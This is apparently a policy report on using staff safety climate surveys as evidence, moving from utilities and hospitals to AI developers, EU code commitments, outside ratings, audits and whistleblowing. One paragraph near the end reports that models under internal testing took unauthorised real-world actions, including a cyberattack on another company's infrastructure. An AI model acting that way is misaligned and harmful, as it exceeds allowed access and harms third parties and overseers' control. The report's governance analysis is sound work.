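An employer can use a less rigorous survey if no reward depends on the results. Battelle Energy Alliance, which runs the Idaho National Laboratory for the US government, surveys its own staff about safety culture. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation* (2024), government assessors noted gaps between the contractor's approach and a scientifically sound survey, but thought it made up for them with self-critical discussion of the results, good communication and improvement actions. A manager can find out that staff misunderstood a question by talking to them, but that is too late if their answers have already decided her bonus.

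The INGAA Foundation's *2024 Contractor Safety Culture Survey Details* describes another survey meant for diagnosis. The foundation, which belongs to the American gas pipeline industry, offers contractors the survey and then an action plan tailored to their results. It asks senior managers to encourage participation. A contractor gains little by inflating its scores, as long as clients do not ask for the results when they award contracts.

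The main danger is that managers ignore the survey results. Staff who report the same broken equipment three years running and see nothing happen may reasonably stop answering. Contra Costa Health's *Safety Culture Assessment* (2024), a Californian county's guidance for industrial sites, treats "visibly addressing the results" as one way an assessment can demonstrate management's commitment. A head nurse can do this without any bonus by telling staff which complaints she has acted on, which she can't fix, and why.

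For a ward with 20 replies, it is usually best to use the survey for diagnosis and require the manager to respond to the results. The score is too uncertain to justify paying anyone for it, but if three nurses say that a particular alarm doesn't work, their manager can check it that afternoon.

### Who runs the survey and who sees the results

The CPUC will choose the evaluators for its new assessments. The four large utilities being assessed must pay for them and may not pass the cost on to customers. An evaluator who wants another contract therefore has to satisfy the regulator, not the company. A company that chooses its own certifier may prefer one with a reputation for leniency. Independent evaluators still need expertise, and ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, wants licensees to use only suitably qualified and experienced people for safety culture assessments.

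Between the CPUC's four-yearly assessments, each utility's senior managers will evaluate their own organisation. The outside evaluator will later compare those evaluations with its own findings. San Diego Gas & Electric's outside assessments are scheduled for 2026 and 2030, so if managers rate the company too favourably in 2027, the evaluator may not contradict them until 2030. The CPUC's staff may check sooner. The staff had proposed a principle that the CPUC should "recognize and mitigate the potential unintended consequences" of the programme, but the final list of principles omits it.

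Companies usually see a draft report before the public does, which gives them a chance to correct errors and perhaps to soften criticism. After Edison's first assessment in 2021, Energy Safety published a list of the changes it had made at the company's request. For example, the draft had described 861 people as Edison employees when they worked for contractors. The list lets readers see that the company corrected facts and did not rewrite the conclusions.

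Unit results need more protection, because respondents in small units are easy to identify. The US Federal Aviation Administration advises against reporting separate results for groups of fewer than eight. Even that may not be enough if readers can subtract one result from another. For example, if a hospital reports that 18 of 30 respondents across two wards are positive, and that 16 of 25 are positive on the larger ward, readers can work out that only two of the five respondents on the smaller ward are positive.

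The people who can fix a problem still have to know which ward has it. One solution is to give each ward's results to its head nurse and the safety office, but not to whoever decides the head nurse's pay. Her superiors would see the results for the whole hospital and a record of what each ward had done in response to its own results. The safety office could still visit a ward with a low score, and the head nurse would have less reason to fear getting one.

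The conflict is harder to resolve with regulators, because the public also has a claim to know. California publishes the documents that utilities submit for their certificates. The utilities asked the CPUC to adopt the confidentiality that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, applies to its assessments. The CPUC declined, though it may reconsider. For reports of individual hazards, Energy Safety recommends a system like the one NASA runs for American aviation. NASA's staff contact the person who reported a problem, write an account that does not identify anyone, and destroy the original, so the public can learn about the hazard without learning who reported it.

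Employers also have to decide how often to change the survey's statements. Keeping the wording fixed makes results comparable from year to year, but it gives managers time to learn which statements lower their score. Changing the wording prevents that, but can itself raise or lower the result. In its 2025 process, Energy Safety kept the survey's three topics but no longer specified how many statements each would have. It can therefore improve the questions, though results will be somewhat harder to compare over time.

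A reasonable compromise is to keep a core of statements for several years, rotate the rest, and report only the core as a trend. When the core has to change, the employer can give the old version to a random half of its staff and the new version to the other half, as AHRQ's contractor did. Managers will argue over every such change if a bonus depends on the score. Basing the bonus on follow-up instead lets the employer replace a bad question without altering anyone's pay.

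## Safety culture measures as evidence about AI developers

Regulators and rating bodies have begun to judge AI developers partly by their safety culture, but they have almost no survey data. None of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, appears to have published safety climate survey results. Anyone who wants to know whether engineers at these companies feel able to object to a risky release has to rely on written policies, news of dismissals and resignations, and the judgement of outside raters.

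### The survey in the European code

The closest thing to an official climate survey for AI developers is one item in a European code of practice. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced models because of their "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm. Companies can sign the code as a way of complying with these duties. Under Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", and the measure gives seven examples of indicators. One is that anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know how to report them, and can understand the company's safety framework, its written plan for managing those risks. Others include leaders explaining the framework to staff, employees using the reporting channels, and no retaliation against people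 who inform the authorities.

The survey has little legal weight. The code is voluntary, and the seven examples are joined by "and/or", so signatories can rely on some and ignore others. The code sets no minimum score, response rate or frequency for the survey. Under Measure 8.1, which covers who is responsible for managing risk, a company that does everything on the list generally counts as having complied. Measure 8.3 offers no such assurance, so even an excellent survey result would not settle whether a company has met its commitment.

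The duties behind the code are binding and have applied since August 2025. From August 2026, the AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could fine a provider for breaching the Act, but not for a poor survey result. Four months is too short for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to have developed a settled practice on how much evidence of a healthy risk culture it will want to see.

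The public may never see that evidence. Signatories keep records of how they manage risk and show them to the AI Office on request, but the code requires them to publish only summaries of their framework and of their reports on individual models, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. A developer whose survey found that half its staff are afraid to speak up could withhold the result from the public without breaking these rules.

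A company that expects a poor result also has a good reason not to run the survey, since it can cite its whistleblower policy instead. If only companies that expect good results survey their staff, the AI Office will see mostly good scores and learn little about the other companies.

The three parts of the survey also differ in how easily a company can improve them. An email to all staff could make most of them aware of a reporting channel within a day. The rise in awareness would be genuine, but staff might be just as afraid to use the channel. A company that averaged the three results could use the higher awareness score to hide that fear.

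None of the three covers whether raising concerns changes anything. NHS staff, for example, are more likely to feel secure raising a clinical concern than to think their organisation would address it. An AI company where everyone felt free to call a model too dangerous could score 100% on comfort with raising concerns, even if management released the model anyway.

### How outsiders rate the culture

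The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, especially from AI. Under one of the index's indicators, on reporting culture, best practice includes at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months.

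The index cites no such survey for any of the nine companies. Its evidence on their reporting culture is mainly lawsuits, dismissals, leaks and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid former employees to criticise the company. The Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, and five returned it. The questions on whistleblowing cover policies, channels and protections but do not request staff survey results, even though the institute has set a pass mark for those results.

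A low number of public leaks is hard to interpret, because employees may be resolving problems internally or may be afraid of being caught. The institute assumes the first and counts few leaks as a good sign. The index reports no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean contented staff, frightened staff or less attention from journalists. All three companies received an F for governance and accountability, so the expert reviewers evidently did not take the silence as proof of a healthy culture. That grade also covers company structure and whistleblowing policies, and the reviewers chose their own weights, so nobody can tell how much the reporting culture contributed. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

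A rating from December 2025 relies even more on documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' written frameworks against 65 criteria. Eight of the companies scored 10% or less on the risk culture criterion. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 50% for a tentative commitment to survey employees "for their views and projections of important future developments in AI".

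That is a forecasting survey. xAI might learn from it when its engineers expect a model to be able to help someone build a biological weapon, which would help with planning, but not whether one of those engineers would dare to hold up a release. The criteria follow *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which treats risk culture as shaping the daily decisions of people several levels below senior management, and a forecast is only loosely connected to that culture. The rating gave credit for having a survey, regardless of what it measured, much as Fortescue's pay report listed a participation rate under the heading "culture".

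This had a limited effect on xAI's overall risk governance score, which was 16%, below the median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies may not do what they have written, and that the scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Anthropic also received 50% for mandatory information security training, a real commitment that covers only one kind of risk.

The two ratings differ sharply on how far companies protect employees who speak up. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its speak-up culture and OpenAI 25%. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of whistleblowing policies and gave xAI 1.0 out of 10 and OpenAI 5.4. This is probably mostly because the raters looked at different documents. xAI's framework promises whistleblower protections, while OpenAI has published a full policy, which earns points for details that a general promise lacks.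 Neither rating is based on asking employees, and a reader who saw only one would misjudge how certain it is.

Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that its work was "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If he is right, the index has become a governance signal, and companies have a reason to improve whatever its reviewers can see, which at present is mostly documents. OpenAI, for example, describes an Integrity Line that has let employees raise concerns anonymously since April 2024. The line may well be useful, but outsiders cannot tell from a description how many employees trust it. All nine companies in the index scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. Companies can publish such figures, since Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens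 release annual whistleblowing statistics.

### Auditors and an outside survey

Independent auditors could learn more than someone who only reads documents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts examine whole companies instead of single models, with access to internal records and interviews with staff. Automated checks would track the parts of a company that change quickly, while auditors would return periodically to assess slower-moving matters, including safety culture, in depth. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own criteria, protect those criteria against gaming and disclose their financial relationships.

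The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular AI system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly, so this is probably the first level at which a finding about culture would mean much. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

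Safety culture may also change faster at an AI developer than the proposal assumes. A company can reorganise a safety team or lose its leaders within weeks, and an assessment from the previous spring would then describe a team that no longer exists. The auditors plan extra reviews after major events, which could cover this if they counted the departure of several safety staff as one.

*Auditing of AI* (2024) draws on the history of workplace safety audits to warn that audits can become a box-ticking exercise and create a false sense of security. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hazard in organisations where people perform risk management for its own sake and it no longer reduces risk. An audit that checked only whether a company had run a culture survey would invite this kind of box-ticking.

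The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an outside non-profit that supports people in the industry who want to raise concerns, runs an anonymous survey open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI does not compare companies, and it tells respondents that making their employer look better or worse will neither help nor hurt it. This removes one reason to flatter the employer, which also has no part in distributing the questions. AIWI plans to publish a report.

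The design also has weaknesses. Respondents need not name their employer, so the results may not show which company has a problem. People who already worry about safety are probably more likely to hear of the survey and complete it, and without a list of everyone invited, AIWI cannot calculate a meaningful response rate. To keep out impostors, AIWI asks questions that only insiders could answer and monitors how people complete the form, but on the same page it promises to collect no metadata. Nervous engineers who notice both statements might decide not to respond.

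### What employees can see

The best reason to survey AI developers' staff is that they see many of the risks first. A few people testing a model may discover worrying behaviour by accident. Most staff concerns would never reach a whistleblower channel, and ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report violations of the law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 open letter that these laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Staff can report such risks in a survey without accusing their employer of a crime.

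Journalists have reported employees' fears for years. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a US government-commissioned report that found significant concerns among workers at leading AI companies. In November 2026, the news site Axios reported similar fears at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the Axios report, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, staff believed that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely and accused managers of putting the technology race ahead of safety.

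These reports are valuable warnings, but they don't show how widespread the fears are. "Many employees" could mean 50 people or half the company. Public letters have the same limitation. Only 13 people signed the 2024 letter, and colleagues who didn't sign may have disagreed with it, been afraid to sign or never seen it. A survey sent to every employee also counts those who are content or undecided, and repeating it would show the board whether the worried group is growing.

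The Axios report also shows why the choice of questions matters. Employees who tell a journalist that a model is too dangerous may have freely told their managers the same thing. If so, they would accurately give their company a high score for comfort in raising concerns, even though they objected to what the managers decided.

A safety climate survey can also help when only a few people hold the important knowledge. Kroll and colleagues point out that some people at NASA and its contractors knew of the problem with the space shuttle *Challenger*'s rubber seals before it exploded in 1986. The organisation failed to put that knowledge together and act on it. Separate survey results for each team might have shown where people had stopped expecting anyone to listen, though they would not have identified the seals.

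### Why their answers may mislead

Employees of AI developers often own shares in their company, which gives them a personal interest in its reputation, but the size of that interest is easy to exaggerate. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in shares, and each point lost on a published climate score cuts their value by 0.1%. A one-point fall would cost her $2,000. But among 1,000 respondents, her answer moves the score by only a tenth of a point, so answering favourably protects about $200. The assumed effect on the share price is also generous, since 0.1% of a $500 billion company is $500 million.

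If shares influence an employee's survey answers, it is probably through fear of losing her job or her right to the shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. According to AIWI, this put about $2 million in shares at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its agreements. Speaking publicly, as Kokotajlo did, is far riskier than answering an anonymous survey. Still, an employee with most of her wealth in one company needs only a slight doubt about anonymity to choose the safer answer.

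Dismissals can add to that doubt even when the company acted properly. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation is nearly impossible to prove, and that this is itself a message to everyone still at the company. Her former colleagues probably cannot tell which account is right, and some may become more cautious in case hers is. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) makes a broader argument from later dismissals at OpenAI. Koch also co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues and works with whistleblowers, so the two are not independent assessments.

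*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves during meetings because they feared damage to their reputation. This fear should have less effect on answers to an anonymous survey, which is an argument for using one. But in a small team, people may recognise each other's opinions even without names.

Loyalty could distort answers in a way that is unusual outside this industry. Many employees believe that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, and that their own company is more careful than its rivals. Such an employee might rate her company generously for fear that a poor score would send customers and recruits to a company she considers worse. Another might answer harshly, hoping to provoke regulation. Nobody has measured either effect, and they could partly cancel out in the average while still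 making each answer less informative.

Anonymity is also harder to promise at a company that builds language models. If a survey includes a comment box, the employer could try to identify who wrote each comment by comparing its style with a large archive of staff messages, and it has unusually good tools for doing this. Because employees know this, even if no company has ever done so, an outside survey organisation should keep the comments and pass on only summaries, or leave the box out.

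The hardest problem is that AI developers have no equivalent of an injury rate. Researchers could show that safety climate scores correlate with injuries because factories and hospitals record a lot of harm. AI developers do have incidents. The business magazine Fortune (2026) describes models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI that took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. But the number of known incidents depends on how closely a company watches its models, so a careful developer may appear to have more. The disasters that worry people most have not happened, and some could be irreversible, which leaves no chance to learn from a long series of accidents.

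There are also too few companies to test whether scores predict incidents. With nine companies, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 62 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.35, which is about as strong as those Payne and colleagues found at a manufacturer. When the European safety chapter was written, its drafters expected its rules for the most advanced models to cover only 5 to 15 companies. A large developer could compare its own teams instead, but a team that tests models for dangerous abilities will find more problems than one that designs the billing page, regardless of their scores.

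### How an average hides the safety team

Suppose all 1,000 employees of an AI company answer a survey about whether they are comfortable raising concerns. Among the 40 who work on safety, 22 (55%) are comfortable. Among the other 960, 898 (93.5%) are. The company's score is 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. It could truthfully publish that score, which is far above the Future of Life Institute's 70% mark, even though almost half of the people whose job is to find dangers are not comfortable reporting them.

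The total would hardly react if things got worse, and ordinary events could make the team's own score look better.

| What happens | Safety team | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone replies | 22 of 40 (55%) | 920 of 1,000 (92%) |
| None of the safety team is comfortable any longer | 0 of 40 (0%) | 898 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Ten of the 18 uncomfortable safety staff do not reply | 22 of 30 (73%) | 920 of 990 (93%) |
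| Ten of the 18 resign and ten comfortable recruits replace them | 32 of 40 (80%) | 930 of 1,000 (93%) |

The last row shows a managed rise in which nobody lies. The safety team's score rises by 25 points after ten experienced critics leave the company, because the survey covers only current staff. This matters at AI developers because unhappy safety researchers do resign, and some explain their reasons publicly. For example, NewsRadio 1040 WHO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) summarises an essay in which a former OpenAI employee, David Robinson, criticised the company's culture and called for standards like those of the nuclear industry.

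A result from 40 people is imprecise, but chance cannot explain a gap this large. If safety staff had the same 93.5% probability of answering positively as everyone else, about 37 of the 40 would do so, and a result of only 22 (55%) would be practically impossible. But a rise from 55% to 65% the next year could easily be due to chance.

Safety staff may have given the low score because they raised more concerns than their colleagues and had more of them rejected. They may also know more about what can go wrong when someone objects, which a recruiter or a salesperson has never had to do. Either explanation would make their answers more useful than the company's average. But people who choose safety work may be more critical of their employers in general, and interviews could help to establish whether they are.

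### Applying the lessons

No researcher seems to have tested a safety climate survey at an AI developer, so any advice on using one there is inferred from hospitals, railways, utilities and factories, and some of that advice applies better than the rest.

The AI Office could start by asking every signatory of the European code whether it has surveyed its staff, what questions it asked, how many people in each part of the company replied, what they answered and what the company did next. Asking all of them would stop companies from presenting survey results only when they are favorable. The code already expects signatories to provide evidence on request, although a company might dispute whether this includes complete survey results. The office should not set a minimum score, because ratings tend to rise when pay or promotion depends on them, and a possible fine would raise the stakes much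 further. Leapfrog and California both offer precedents for rewarding follow-up instead.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaches its own safety framework, though lawyers cannot yet say exactly what counts as a violation. A company that wrote "at least 90% of staff will feel able to raise concerns" into its framework might therefore make that figure a legal target. A sensible lawyer would advise it to write that it "may" survey employees, which would tell outsiders less. Regulators would do better to require companies to run the survey and publish the results, without requiring a particular score.

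A single outside organisation could run the same survey at every signatory, as a national centre does for the NHS. With at most 15 or so companies, this would be cheap. An NHS trust's chief executive could hardly press enough people to change its score, but the leader of a 40-person safety team could speak to all of them in one meeting, so the outside organisation would also have to interview some staff, chosen at random and at short notice. Union Pacific employees told railway inspectors in person about coaching, and AI employees might do the same. The chairs who led the drafting of the European safety chapter have recommended that the AI Office open its own whistleblower channel, which would give staff another way to report pressure over the survey.

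The regulator could also compare staff survey answers with company records. California's law, like a similar one in Illinois, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If 90% of staff say they trust the channel but the company sent only half of the updates on time, the regulator should find out why. Few reports and high trust could mean that there is little to report, or that staff have never tried the channel. This check resembles inspecting a sample of completed repairs at a chemical plant, except that a software company can alter its records more easily than a plant can hide a broken valve.

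A board needs more detail than a regulator publishes. It should see separate results for safety researchers, for the people who test models before release and for security staff, along with how many people in each group replied and how many left during the year. It should also expect some low scores by chance. If a company has 25 teams of 40 people and every employee has the same 92% probability of a positive answer, there is about a 62% chance that at least one team will score 83% or lower. A score of 55% would be far too low to attribute to chance, but a director who demanded an explanation for every score near 83% would waste managers' time and teach them to fear the survey.

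The board can add a survey question about whether managers would act on a concern, then compare the answers with actual decisions. For each of the last three major releases, it could ask for the written objections that staff raised, who answered them and what changed. Someone independent of management should then ask the people who objected whether the record is complete. This follows the advice to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and it probably suits AI developers well because release decisions usually produce test results and messages that can be checked. The review would miss objections that people were too afraid to write down, but the survey can help detect them.

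Executives' pay should not depend on the climate score. Executives hold shares whose value may depend on releasing models quickly, so some directors might reasonably want a safety bonus as a counterweight. That bonus should reward executives for dealing with what staff report, and someone outside management should check that they have done so. Former employees can help with the checking if the company frees them from any agreement not to criticise it.

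Rating bodies could get better evidence by asking companies for it. The Future of Life Institute already sends companies a questionnaire, and could use it to request the full results of any safety climate survey, including the question wording, the response rates and the results for safety staff. It could also report separately what a company has promised, what it has done and what its employees say. xAI's possible forecasting survey would then be listed as a promise about planning and would not count as evidence of safety culture.

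The 70% mark needs more care because a company that publishes an honest 60% may look worse than one that has never surveyed its staff. A rating body can avoid this by crediting disclosure and follow-up at any score and marking companies that publish nothing as unknown. Otherwise, a company that finds that only 22 of its 40 safety staff feel able to speak up has a reason to withhold the result.
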